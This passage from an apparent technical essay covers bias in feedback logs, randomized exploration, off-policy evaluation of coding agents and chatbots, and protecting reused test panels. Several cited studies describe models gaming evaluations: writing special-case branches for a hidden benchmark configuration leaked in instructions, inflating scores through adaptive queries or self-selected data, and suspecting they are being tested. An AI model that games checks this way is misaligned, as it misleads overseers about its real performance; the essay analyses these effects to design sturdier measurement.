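Recommender systems, which choose the videos, articles or products people see, have had this problem for much longer. Users can react only to what the system recommends, so their reactions are a biased sample. The review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that training on these reactions amplifies the bias, and testing on them biases the evaluation too. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how popular items become more dominant with each round while others remain obscure.

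Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, using 100 users with fixed tastes. When the researchers trained a recommendation algorithm only once, users' choices briefly became slightly more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations. When they retrained it every round, choices kept becoming more alike without a corresponding benefit to users. The researchers also warn that test data collected under one system favours similar systems. Similarly, if a coding agent always repairs a failing test in the same way, its logs will contain evidence for only that method.

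Logs can be misleading even about options the system shows, because the system controls when they appear. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The table shows the percentage of pages on which users clicked the second ad, broken down by the system's predicted probability of a click on each ad.

| | All pages | Low estimate for second ad | High estimate for second ad |
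|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate for top ad | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High estimate for top ad | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Across all pages, a popular top ad seems to help the ad below it, but within each of the other two columns it seems to hurt. The most likely explanation is that people who want to buy something click on more ads in every position, and the system predicts this from their searches. Similarly, if an agent attempted large rewrites only in tidy, well-tested projects, they could misleadingly look safer than small edits.

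Splitting the data this way works only if the analyst knows what to split it by. Random choice also deals with causes nobody has thought of, because a random number is unrelated to the user's intentions or the state of the project.

### Choosing at random and recording the odds

A company could explore as follows:

1. List the acceptable actions for each request. A completion tool might show a suggestion or withhold it, while an agent might edit at once, run the tests first or ask a question.
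2. Use a random number to select a small share of requests, say 2%, for exploration.
3. In those requests, choose among the acceptable actions with fixed probabilities. In all others, follow the current policy.
4. At the moment of choice, record the context, the available actions, the action taken, its propensity, the model version and the reward version.
5. After a fixed waiting time, add the user's reaction, or record that there was none.

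The propensity is the probability that the system would choose the action it took. Suppose the system splits the 2% of requests used for exploration evenly between showing and withholding a suggestion. It then shows a suggestion 1% of the time in cases where the current policy would always withhold one. Each of these suggestions has a propensity of 0.01, so it is weighted to represent about 100 similar requests, nearly all of which received no suggestion. Off-policy evaluation uses these weights to estimate how another version would have scored.

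The training method behind Tab already relies on the model behaving somewhat randomly. But as training makes the model less likely to offer suggestions in some situation, Cursor will get less evidence about whether silence is still right there. Choosing at random whether to make a suggestion in a fixed share of requests prevents this. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so doing this in one request out of 10,000 would still give 40,000 random choices daily. Since the same model writes the suggestions and decides whether to make them, Cursor would also need a way to make it write one when it would normally write nothing.

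Small mistakes in the log can make the estimates badly wrong. Agarwal and colleagues built a system that chose news stories for the home page of MSN, Microsoft's news site, and explored in 33% of its choices. They took one day of its data, damaged the training portion in several ways, and compared the performance estimated from each damaged log with the performance on intact test data.

| Error in the training data | Ratio of predicted to actual performance |
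|---|---|
| None | Within 5% |
| Browsing history reset in 20% of records | 1.2 |
| Clicks on the two most popular articles counted early | 1.3 |
| Demographic details deleted | 2.4 |
| Different article substituted in 10% of records, with the old propensity | 3.0 |
| Chosen article marked in the input | 8.7 |

The substitution error is easy to make with a coding agent. If a safety filter replaces the agent's edit and the log keeps only the replacement, the recorded propensity is for the original edit, which the user never saw. The log should therefore include both edits.

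The fixed waiting time matters because a developer may accept an edit in seconds and take an hour to find a reason to undo it. Without a uniform wait, the training data would favour whatever pleases users quickly. The reward version matters because a score of 0.6 from a reward that counts only acceptances isn't equivalent to 0.6 from one that also subtracts complaints. If the company also keeps the raw reactions, it can recalculate old scores under a new version of the reward.

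### Exploring to learn and exploring to measure

A company exploring to improve its agent should favour uncertain but promising actions and train on the results. MSN used a simpler method, making its exploratory choices uniformly at random. Training on the results still raised the click rate on one part of its home page by more than 25% over two weeks, compared with the order editors had chosen.

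In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a method that gives uncertain videos more of a chance on a short-video platform. Instead of ranking each video by its predicted score, their system drew a score at random from a range around the prediction, and the range tended to be wider for new and unpopular videos. They tested it for six weeks, with 0.3% of traffic in each group. Positive reactions to new videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users rose too. (A model that predicts survey answers determined who counted as satisfied.)

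Exploring to measure is meant to estimate how a version performs, including in situations where its policy would normally do something else. For this, the company should fix the probabilities in advance and include unpromising actions as well as promising ones. It must also keep the data out of training, because an agent trained on a session has already adjusted to what that user happened to accept, so its score on that session will be too high.

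Bottou and colleagues make the same point about confidence intervals, which are unreliable when an optimizer picked the setting because it did best on the same data. Once the company has finished judging versions with a batch of measurement data, it can train on that batch, as long as it collects a new one for the next version.

The Bing team randomly varied the minimum score that an ad needed to appear above the search results, mostly between about half and 1.7 times the usual value, on 22 million pages over five weeks. It used these data to estimate the effect of lowering the minimum by about 18%, and the estimates closely matched what happened on a separate group of pages with that setting. The randomized pages showed slightly more ads above the search results than a group without randomization, but clicks and revenue didn't differ significantly.

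A code-suggestion tool could vary its threshold in the same way. In 2022, Copilot skipped suggestions that scored below 15% on what was probably an estimate of how likely the user was to accept them. If GitHub had varied the threshold between 10% and 20%, it could have learned whether Copilot was hiding useful suggestions that scored just below 15%. Users would still have been spared suggestions that scored below 10%, but GitHub would have learned nothing about those.

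### A frozen comparison group

Exploration doesn't show whether users are changing, so a company can also randomly assign some users to a version of the agent that it stops updating. Suppose acceptance of the current agent rises from 72% to 78% in six months, while acceptance of the frozen version rises from 72% to 76%. Then about four points of the six-point rise probably come from changes in users or their work, and two from changes in the agent.

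Ordinary A/B tests don't provide this comparison if each new version is tested only against the one before it. Microsoft replaced Copilot's three suggestion models in two phases, and the second phase used the winner of the first as its baseline. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* therefore gives no figure for the total effect. Small losses can add up unnoticed in such a sequence. If ten releases each reduce accepted suggestions by 1%, the total loss is nearly 10%. In the test of hiding ignored suggestions, the margin of error for accepted suggestions was about six percentage points, which is too wide to reliably detect a 1% loss.

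The frozen version must not learn from the other group's data. Su and colleagues faced this problem because a video that became popular through exploration would also reach the comparison group. They solved it by dividing the videos as well as the users so that, for example, 5% of users explored 5% of the videos. In this setup, exploration produced a 119% increase in the number of videos that went on to get more than 100 positive reactions within a week, and an increase of about 50% in the number that reached much higher totals within three months. Ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show no benefit or a loss. A company that trains all its agents on pooled logs would have the same problem, because whatever one group discovers improves the agent the other group uses.

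A frozen version also goes out of date. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a news policy on one day and then left it unchanged, it got 73% as many clicks as a fresh policy on the second day and 46% on the third. Code changes more slowly than news, but an agent frozen for a year may lack information about the latest version of a library. If acceptance falls in the frozen group, users may have become stricter, or their projects may have changed.

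The frozen group also won't reveal habits that users acquire from the new agent, such as checking its edits less carefully. The company could look for these habits by briefly returning some randomly chosen users to the old version. If they accept more of its edits than the frozen group, which has used it all along, the new agent has probably changed how they judge edits.

### The costs of exploring

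Exploration gives some users worse service. In recommender systems the loss can be tiny, since one odd video among many does little harm. Google's *Online Matching* (2023) reports a 0.05% loss of engagement in an experiment that used 6% of user traffic to explore a tenth of the new videos. An unwanted code suggestion distracts a developer for a moment, but if an agent takes its second-best approach to a long task, the developer may lose an afternoon. A company might therefore explore only in the early steps, where a mistake is easy to undo.

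Some actions are too risky to randomize. Bottou and colleagues note that certain advertising policies are known to encourage fraud, and that Bing couldn't simply randomize advertisers' bids because advertisers expect to pay prices based on the bids they made. Similarly, no company should let an agent delete a customer's database as an experiment, even 1% of the time. Such an action has a propensity of zero, so the company can't learn its effects from the logs and has to study it in an isolated test environment.

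Rare failures are the hardest to measure. With 100,000 sessions a day and an exploration share of 2%, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions will appear in an exploratory session about once every five days. Agarwal and colleagues give a formula in which the margin of error grows with the inverse square root of the smallest probability, so exploring a hundredth as often makes the margin ten times as wide. One remedy is to explore more often where hidden failures seem likely, such as in edits to login code. The estimates stay unbiased as long as the log records the higher propensities.

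### Random choice and users' mistakes

Randomization removes the bias caused by the system's choice of what to show, but it doesn't make acceptance a better sign of quality. If users accept 70% of failures, as in case B of the earlier example, they will also accept about 70% of the failures in a random sample, and the log will record those failures as accepted.

Agarwal and colleagues leave the choice of reward to whoever uses their system. At MSN, visits per user and average visit length held steady or improved as clicks rose. This suggests that clicks were a reasonable goal there, although visits are usage signals too. Bottou and colleagues point out that a search engine can easily raise its revenue in ways that hurt users and advertisers, so they recommend also having people judge whether the ads are relevant. Coding agents need a similar check, such as having experts label a sample of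 sessions. If the sample includes exploratory sessions, the experts can also judge suggestions that the agent would normally withhold, and the propensities show how much weight to give each one.

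## Off-policy evaluation: estimating how another version would have scored

Off-policy evaluation uses the logged choices and propensities of one version to estimate how another would have scored on the same requests. The alternative is an A/B test, which takes time and gives some users a version that may be worse.

### Four estimators

Suppose a coding agent can handle a request by making a small edit (option A) or rewriting the whole function (option B). Over 1,000 requests, it chose A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Users accepted 270 of the 900 A's and 50 of the 100 B's. The company wants to know how often users would accept the work of a new version that always chose B.

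Inverse propensity scoring gives each logged request a weight:

*w* = new version's probability of taking the logged action ÷ propensity of that action.

Each B gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, and each A gets 0, because the new version would never choose it. If the reward *r* is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and the log has *n* requests, the estimate is

(sum of *w* × *r*) ÷ *n* = (50 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 0.50.

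The standard error is about 0.07, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.64. The interval is wide for a log of 1,000 requests because only the 100 B's count.

Part of the error comes from luck in how often the system chose B. If it had happened to choose B 110 times, with 55 acceptances, the estimate would have been 0.55, even though users still accepted half of the B's. Self-normalized inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

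(sum of *w* × *r*) ÷ (sum of *w*) = 550 ÷ 1,100 = 0.50.

Its standard error here is about 0.05. It has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows, but *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) reports that it worked better in practice than capping large weights.

The direct method uses no weights. It trains a model to predict the reward from the request and the action, and averages the predictions *q* for the actions the new version would take:

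(sum of *q*(new action)) ÷ *n*.

Meta did something similar when it compared chatbots by their predicted hearts. The direct method's estimates vary little from sample to sample, but they can all be wrong in the same direction. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the model is trained without regard to the version being evaluated, so it may be accurate mainly for actions that this version won't take. Here, nine-tenths of the training data would come from A.

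Doubly robust estimation starts from the prediction and adds a weighted correction:

(sum of [*q*(new action) + *w* × (*r* − *q*(logged action))]) ÷ *n*.

If the model predicts an acceptance rate of 0.40 for every B, the direct method gives 0.40. But users accepted 50 of the 100 B's, 10 more than predicted. Each B has a weight of 10, so the correction is 10 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.10, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.50.

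Dudík and colleagues proved that the bias of this estimate depends on the product of two errors, one in the predictions and one in the propensities, so it disappears if either error is zero. Suppose the predictions for B are 0.10 too high, and the system's real probability of choosing B was 10% lower than recorded. The direct method would be off by 0.10, inverse propensity scoring by 0.05, and the doubly robust estimate by only 0.01.

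### What the log must contain

Inverse propensity scoring needs accurate propensities. If nobody logged them, the company has to estimate them or rely on a model of the rewards. *Beyond IPS* (2026) tested this on a commercial ranking system that had not logged its propensities. The best of the direct estimators put the leading candidate 0.15% ahead of the runner-up, with a 95% interval from −0.31% to 0.60%, and the order reversed in 24 of 50 subsamples. The paper concludes that only an A/B test could separate the two.

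The old and new versions also have to overlap, meaning that for each kind of request, the old version sometimes took every action the new one would take. Suppose the system never tried B on requests about login code, which make up half the total. The log would then contain about 50 B's, 25 of them accepted, and no data on B for login code. Inverse propensity scoring would give 0.25, as if users would have rejected every B there, while the self-normalized version would give 0.50, as if they would have accepted B there as often as elsewhere. A warning sign is that the weights would average 0.5 instead of about 1.

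Choosing the version with the highest self-normalized estimate makes this problem worse. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) explains that a version's estimate can rise as its actions move away from the logged ones, because the sum of the weights shrinks. A team that optimizes the estimate will therefore tend to favour versions it knows little about.

Overlap can also exist but be too thin to use. With a propensity of 0.001, a single acceptance counts as much as 1,000 ordinary ones. The effective sample size measures how much usable data remains:

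(sum of *w*)² ÷ (sum of *w*²).

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ (100 × 10²) = 100, or 10% of the log. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* recommends rejecting any estimate whose effective sample size is below 1% of the log.

Exploring all actions equally doesn't guarantee a useful log. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example with 1,000 records in which this approach can produce estimates near 0 or 1. If a company can guess which actions future versions are likely to take, it can get a more useful log by exploring those actions.

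Finally, users have to behave the same way under the new version. The users in the example saw a rewritten function once in every ten requests. If they saw one every time, they might stop reading the rewrites and accept more of them, or get tired of them and accept fewer. Reweighting the old log can't correct for such a change in behavior.

### Acceptance and sound work

Now suppose reviewers check the accepted edits and find faults in 10% of the A's and 40% of the B's.

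| | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 30% | 50% |
| Accepted and sound | 27% | 30% |
| Accepted but faulty | 3% | 20% |

B leads by 20 points in acceptance but by only 3 in sound accepted work. The standard error of that 3-point lead is about 5 points, so the log doesn't show that B would produce more sound accepted work. It does show that B would put much more faulty code into users' projects, with a difference of 17 points and a standard error of about 4.

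The estimate of 0.50 was correct as an estimate of acceptance, but weighting leaves the gap between acceptance and quality as it was.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, studied the same problem in companies that assign different language models to different kinds of work. A model may look good in the log because it received easy requests, or because the scoring method gives higher scores to its style. Re-running randomly chosen requests corrects for the first but not the second. In a production log that recorded both a proxy score and the outcome it stood for, choosing models by the raw log lost 1.76 thousandths of the outcome value per request, compared with the best assignment. Their method, which uses randomized re-evaluations, reduced the loss to 1.57 thousandths. They found that even an exact correction for which requests each model received would leave most of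 the loss.

### Why long sessions are hard

An agent session has many steps, and its weight is the product of the probability ratios at each one. If the new version is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 logged steps, the session's weight is 2²⁰, or about one million. If it is half as likely each time, the weight is less than one millionth. A few sessions can therefore determine the whole estimate.

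How quickly this happens depends on how different the versions are. Suppose that at each of the 20 steps the old version chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the new one takes the first action 90% of the time. A log of 100,000 sessions will then have an effective sample size of about five. If the new version takes the first action only 60% of the time, the effective sample size is about 46,000. So the method can work for a small change over a few steps.

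But a language model makes a choice at every token. Over 1,000 tokens, even the smaller of these two changes would leave almost no usable data. A company can record the probabilities a model assigned to its own text, but *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) notes that the probability of any particular reply is very small.

There are several remedies, and each has a price:

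- **Clipping** caps the weights. With a cap of 5 in the example, inverse propensity scoring would estimate B's acceptance at 25% instead of 50%, and its rate of accepted faults at 10% instead of 20%. The largest weights belong to actions that the old version rarely took, so clipping tends to hide the failures that a new version would make more common.
- **Per-step weights** count only the choices made before a reward. In the session with a ratio of 2 at every step, a complaint after step 5 would have a weight of 32. But a verdict on the finished work comes at the end and still gets the full product. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that per-step weights don't always reduce the variance in sessions of limited length.
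- **Leaving out unimportant steps** shortens the product. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) proposes this for situations where the choice hardly matters, such as which of two files an agent reads first. The estimate will be biased if the choice did matter.
- **Broader actions** reduce the number of choices. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) treats the choice of prompt as the action, so the log needs a propensity for each prompt and not for each sentence. This can evaluate a new way of choosing prompts for the same model.
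- **Learned models** can predict the reward or simulate the rest of the session, but their errors may accumulate from step to step.

### Results with language models

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) used broad actions with a deployed health coach, considering only whether it used a tool, such as a web search, and whether it answered briefly or in detail. Seven students had rated 280 of its replies. Ozolcer and Bae estimated the propensities from the log, capped the weights at 50 and evaluated each turn separately.

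Always using a tool had the highest estimated total score, 0.304, but the 95% interval ran from 0.001 to 0.524. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, this policy had worse estimates than never using a tool, both for satisfaction and for a score based on how well the tools worked. With seven students divided into four groups, this difference could reflect the preferences of one or two of them.

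The result also depended on how the researchers combined the scores for tool results and satisfaction. Averaged over all users, always using a tool did worse than never using one on both scores. Always using a tool ranked first only when the researchers gave tool results more weight for users with high health literacy and satisfaction more weight for the others. Even with good propensities, a company can change which version ranks first by redefining the reward.

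Weighting whole replies has worked badly even without long sessions. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) collected replies to 4,961 prompts from five chatbot versions and tried to rank the versions. Self-normalized weighting put 38% of pairs in the right order, when guessing would get 50%. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% to above 80% for the versions that differed from the logging model, but accuracy rose only to 47%. The logging model had rarely written the kinds of replies those versions typically wrote, and smoothing can't supply them. A large effective sample size is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking.

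The propensities were unreliable too. One of the five versions was identical to the logging model, so all its weights should have been about 1, but its effective sample size was only 26% of the log. The researchers had computed the probabilities by running each finished reply through the model again, and they suspect the error came from differences in how the software handled the text.

Generating new replies from each version worked much better. The researchers calibrated a cheap language model's scores against those of a stronger model, GPT-5, then used the cheap model to score the replies. Its scores ranked 94% of pairs in the same order as GPT-5, but this doesn't show whether users would agree.

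The calibration held for three of the versions but failed for one that the researchers had instructed to be unhelpful. The cheap model overrated that version's replies by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend checking 50 to 200 replies from each new version against the better standard.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reuses human labels from an old model by giving more weight to replies closer in meaning to the new model's. In estimating how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to those of other models, its average error was 0.049, compared with 0.088 for doubly robust estimation and 0.414 for inverse propensity scoring, both of which had to use estimated weights. The method assumes that a judge makes similar errors on replies with similar meanings. That assumption is doubtful for code, where changing "<" to "<=" can make a correct program faulty.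 Xiang and colleagues tested the method only on single replies.

### Results with agents

Replaying old sessions to evaluate a new agent can mislead, because the sessions might have continued differently with that agent. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested this on real software problems by stopping an agent partway through, restoring its working environment and letting a different model continue. After an early switch, about three-quarters of the runs took a different action at the next step, and only 3% to 8% of the remaining logged steps matched what happened. In control runs, where the original model continued, 6% to 35% differed at the first step.

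In five cases, either the switched run solved the problem or the replay predicted that it would. The replay was wrong in all five. There were few such cases because both models were weak and solved at most 3% of the problems, but the result is consistent with the much larger differences in the actions.

In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared estimators on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. In most tests, they made five versions of an agent by replacing different shares of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. These versions should be easy to rank, but the session weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The table shows the average correlation between the estimated and true rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the reverse order.

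| Estimator | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | −0.61 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Direct method | −0.07 |
| Self-normalized weights | 0.48 |
| Learned simulator | 0.82 |

The researchers attribute some of the self-normalized method's success to rounding, because many weights were too small for the computer to represent. Their own method uses the logged sessions to learn how the environment responds, then runs the new agent in a simulation of it. It ranked the versions fairly well, but the uncertainty is large because most tests had only five versions. For one agent, the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1. The researchers also didn't test whether the estimated scores were accurate, and a company would need accurate scores to forecast a failure rate.

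OpenAI has forecast failure rates by simulating only the next reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had an unreleased model write the reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the logarithms of the forecast rates and the rates after release had a correlation of 0.91.

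That correlation partly reflects that some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, in 11 of the 20 categories the forecast was closer than an assumption of no change, but it was not better overall. It did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer in 8 of those 11 categories. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for a behaviour that later occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. Using conversations from an older model would, on its own, have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

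### Estimating which failures users would miss

OpenAI's simulation can show how often a new version fails, but not which failures users would accept, because no user has reacted to the simulated replies. Evaluators can learn that from a log of real reactions if reviewers also establish which sessions failed.

In the example with options A and B, suppose reviewers also check the rejected edits and find that 60% are faulty for each option. Combining these faults with those among the accepted edits gives the following estimates.

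| | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty edits | 45% | 50% |
| Faulty edits that users accept | 7% | 40% |
| Sound edits that users reject | 51% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The difference in the overall failure rate could easily be due to chance. The difference in what users notice is much larger, since they would accept 40% of B's faulty edits but only 7% of A's. A team that checked only rejected edits would miss this, because 60% of them are faulty for both versions. With the audited log, the company can see before the release that users' rejections would catch far fewer of the new version's failures.

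The reviewers could check all 100 B's and a random ninth of the A's, which is 200 edits instead of 1,000. Each checked edit then gets a weight of 1 divided by the product of its propensity and its chance of review. For an A this is 1 ÷ (0.9 × 1/9) = 10, the same as for a B.

These estimates apply to a version that makes the same kind of rewrites as before, but more often. If retraining has also changed how the agent rewrites, the company will have to audit some of the new rewrites.

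## Hidden, sealed and rotating measures

A company that releases a new version every few weeks can't prepare a completely new test for each one. It has to reuse some test cases, and each use can reveal something about them. The company can respond by hiding the test, keeping the results out of training, or changing the test often.

Hiding a measure keeps it secret from the people and models being evaluated. Sealing it keeps its results from flowing back into training. Rotating measures makes them unpredictable, so nobody can foresee the next one. A measure can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a published benchmark is sealed as long as its scores never influence training. A confidential user survey stops being sealed once the company rewards good answers to it.

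### Who responds to what

Sealing a measure, or keeping it out of training, affects what the policy learns more than keeping the measure secret does, because reinforcement learning changes a policy only through the outputs it rewards or penalises. If a company announces that reviewers check 500 sessions a month for security holes but never uses their findings in training, the announcement doesn't push the policy towards hiding the holes. If the company keeps the review secret but adds the findings to the reward, training will favour whatever satisfies the reviewers.

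Both the test cases and the scores have to be sealed, because a model trained on text containing the cases can learn the answers without any reward.

Secrecy and unpredictability matter more for developers and vendors (companies that sell an agent to others), because they respond to what they know about the tests. If a vendor learns that a customer tests for leaked passwords, it may fix those leaks and neglect other security holes, much as Texas teachers focused on the material in the state test.

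A language model can also tailor its work to a hidden test if its instructions reveal the test. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three models speed up programs for graphics chips. In each round, a model proposed a new program, and the system kept it if it scored better than the previous best in certain configurations. At the end, Gallego tested the winner once in a sealed configuration, which the search had never measured. However, the instructions for three tasks disclosed this configuration by mistake, and four of the winning programs contained a special branch for it.

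Gallego then reran these tasks with and without the disclosure, and all four branches disappeared when the instructions no longer mentioned the configuration. In one case, the program's speed on the final check fell from 2.31 times that of the original program to 0.68 times. The share of programs that passed the check stayed about the same, so the leak had inflated only particular results.

Secrecy doesn't help much if the hidden measure is easy to guess. When a setting can take only two or three values, a model can write a branch for each one. In another task, the final check changed the statistical distribution of the data, a change that a program can't easily detect. No model wrote a branch for it. Two programs that ran 8.36 and 6.87 times as fast as the original in the measured configurations ran only 1.18 and 1.02 times as fast on the check. Gallego concludes that hidden checks stay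 valid only if they vary something undisclosed that nobody can list in advance.

Recent models also often suspect that someone is testing them, which favours measures drawn from ordinary use.

### What repeated use reveals

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to show how a held-out set can mislead. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

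The simulated analyst kept a feature only if it correlated with the label in the same direction, by at least one standard deviation, in both sets. About 500 features should pass by chance (10,000 × 0.317 × 0.159). Their correlation with the held-out labels averages only about 0.015, but the analyst combined them into one classifier, which added these small chance correlations together. The classifier was right over 63% of the time on both sets but only half the time on new data.

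A team does something similar if it tries hundreds of small changes to an agent's instructions and keeps those that lower the failure rate on the same panel. No single result is badly wrong, but the combined changes are tuned to the cases in that panel.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, called Thresholdout, reveals as little about the held-out set as possible. Applied to an agent, it would need an open set of cases that developers can use freely and a sealed set that only a program can read:

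1. The program measures a new version's failure rate on both sets.
2. If the rates differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, the program returns the rate on the open set.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the rate on the sealed set with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so developers can't work out the sealed rate by finding exactly where the answer changes. Developers learn almost nothing about the sealed set until they have overfitted to the open one. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the sealed set, as long as the number of overfitted versions grows more slowly than the square of that size. Thresholdout prevented the false 63% in the experiment with random data, but the formal guarantee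 didn't cover that experiment because it used less noise than the proof requires.

A second method, SparseValidate, suits alarms. It answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is the failure rate above 20%?" and limits the number of yes answers, or alarms. Suppose a company has asked 49 such questions and will retire the panel after the second alarm. There are only 1,226 possible sequences of 49 answers with at most two alarms, compared with about 560 trillion without that limit. The chance that the panel gives a misleading answer to the fiftieth question is therefore at most 1,226 times the chance for an unused panel.

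With 1,000 random cases, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the chance that an unused panel understates the failure rate by ten percentage points or more at no more than about two in a billion. Multiplying that by 1,226 still gives only about 2.5 in a million. For an error of five points, the same calculation gives a number above 1, which is uninformative as a limit on a probability. A panel of this size can therefore support many rounds of checking for large declines, but this bound doesn't show that it can do so for small ones.

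### The Ladder

Competition organisers face the same problem, because contestants submit entries repeatedly to raise their place on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an easy attack on ordinary leaderboards. The attacker submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, an attacker who knows nothing about the answers should reach an apparent accuracy of about 61%.

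Their alternative, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so most random submissions reveal nothing. The possible error on an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 to 10,000 multiplies it by ten. The Ladder's guaranteed maximum error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, so the same increase raises it by about a quarter.

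Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition. The ranking hardly changed, so the restriction would have done the contestants little harm.

The margin is important because, as Gallego proved, reporting only which of two candidates did better can be enough to inflate the score, even at one bit per round. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* shows that the Ladder also needs a test set that grows in proportion to the number of accounts using it. Ten teams that share a panel and tell each other their results would need about ten times as many cases as one team.

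A serious drawback of the Ladder for failure detection is that it never reports a decline. If a new version fails twice as often as the best one so far, the Ladder repeats the best version's score. A company could use it to recognise improvements, but would need a separate alarm for declines and have to count how often that alarm goes off.

### A sealed audit with an error budget

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, asked how much false progress an agent can accumulate when its reward is the change in its score on a fixed audit. They use "sealed" more loosely than the definition above, because the agent can't inspect or alter the test cases but its scores still feed its reward. Their result therefore shows what protection remains when some information reaches the agent through its reward.

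The argument depends on counting declines in performance as well as improvements. Suppose an agent's failure rate on the audit goes from 20% to 15%, then to 18%, then to 12%. Measured as improvements, the changes are +5, −3 and +6 points. They add up to 8, the difference between the first rate and the last, because the intermediate rates cancel out (the sum "telescopes"). An agent can't gain extra points by getting worse and then recovering, because the decline subtracts as much as the recovery adds. If the company ignored declines, the total would be 11 points, and an agent that alternated between 15% and 18% could gain three points per cycle indefinitely.

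A real panel has a limited number of cases, so its failure rate can differ from the true rate. Let Δ be the largest such error for any version that training could produce. Only the first and last rates affect the total, and each can be off by at most Δ, so

apparent improvement ≤ true improvement + 2Δ.

If Δ is two points, an apparent improvement of eight points means a true improvement of at least four, no matter how many versions came in between. Mittal and Gupta call 2Δ the false-positive budget. They checked the core of the proof by computer.

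Keeping Δ small takes a lot of cases. For 1,000 possible versions and a panel of 1,000 cases, their formula gives a Δ of about 7.3 points at 95% confidence. Getting it down to two points takes about 13,000 cases. A neural network can also reach far more than 1,000 versions. If it can memorise the panel, Δ becomes so large that the theorem guarantees nothing useful. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a panel of 24 cases, its score appeared to improve by 2.39 while its performance on new cases worsened by 1.50. (The scores measure prediction error on a scale that stops at about 4.6.)

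They also tested a less direct attack, in which the attacker could see scores but not the cases. The attacker made 8,000 queries to a panel of 200 cases, and they repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. The bound, 2Δ, was 1.64.

| How the scores were released | Average false gain | Seeds above the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every score in full | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Scores from a fresh subsample each time | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
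| Rounded scores | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| The Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One score only | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

The full scores let the attacker reach models on which the panel's error was much larger than the assumed Δ. Fresh subsampling kept the false gain below the bound, but at 1.37 it was still large. The other three methods stopped the attack completely. However, scores rounded coarsely enough to defeat an attacker will also hide small real declines.

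A larger panel also helped. The attack succeeded with every seed on panels of up to 800 cases and with none on panels of 3,200 or more. These sizes apply to 8,000 queries about a very simple prediction task, so a company shouldn't use them as a rule for coding agents.

In another of their experiments, an agent's apparent progress was about 40 times as large when they scored it on data it had selected for itself as when they scored it on the fixed audit. An agent judged by its own users' reactions also influences the data it is scored on, since its behaviour affects which requests users make and which sessions they abandon.

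### How much harm reuse does in practice

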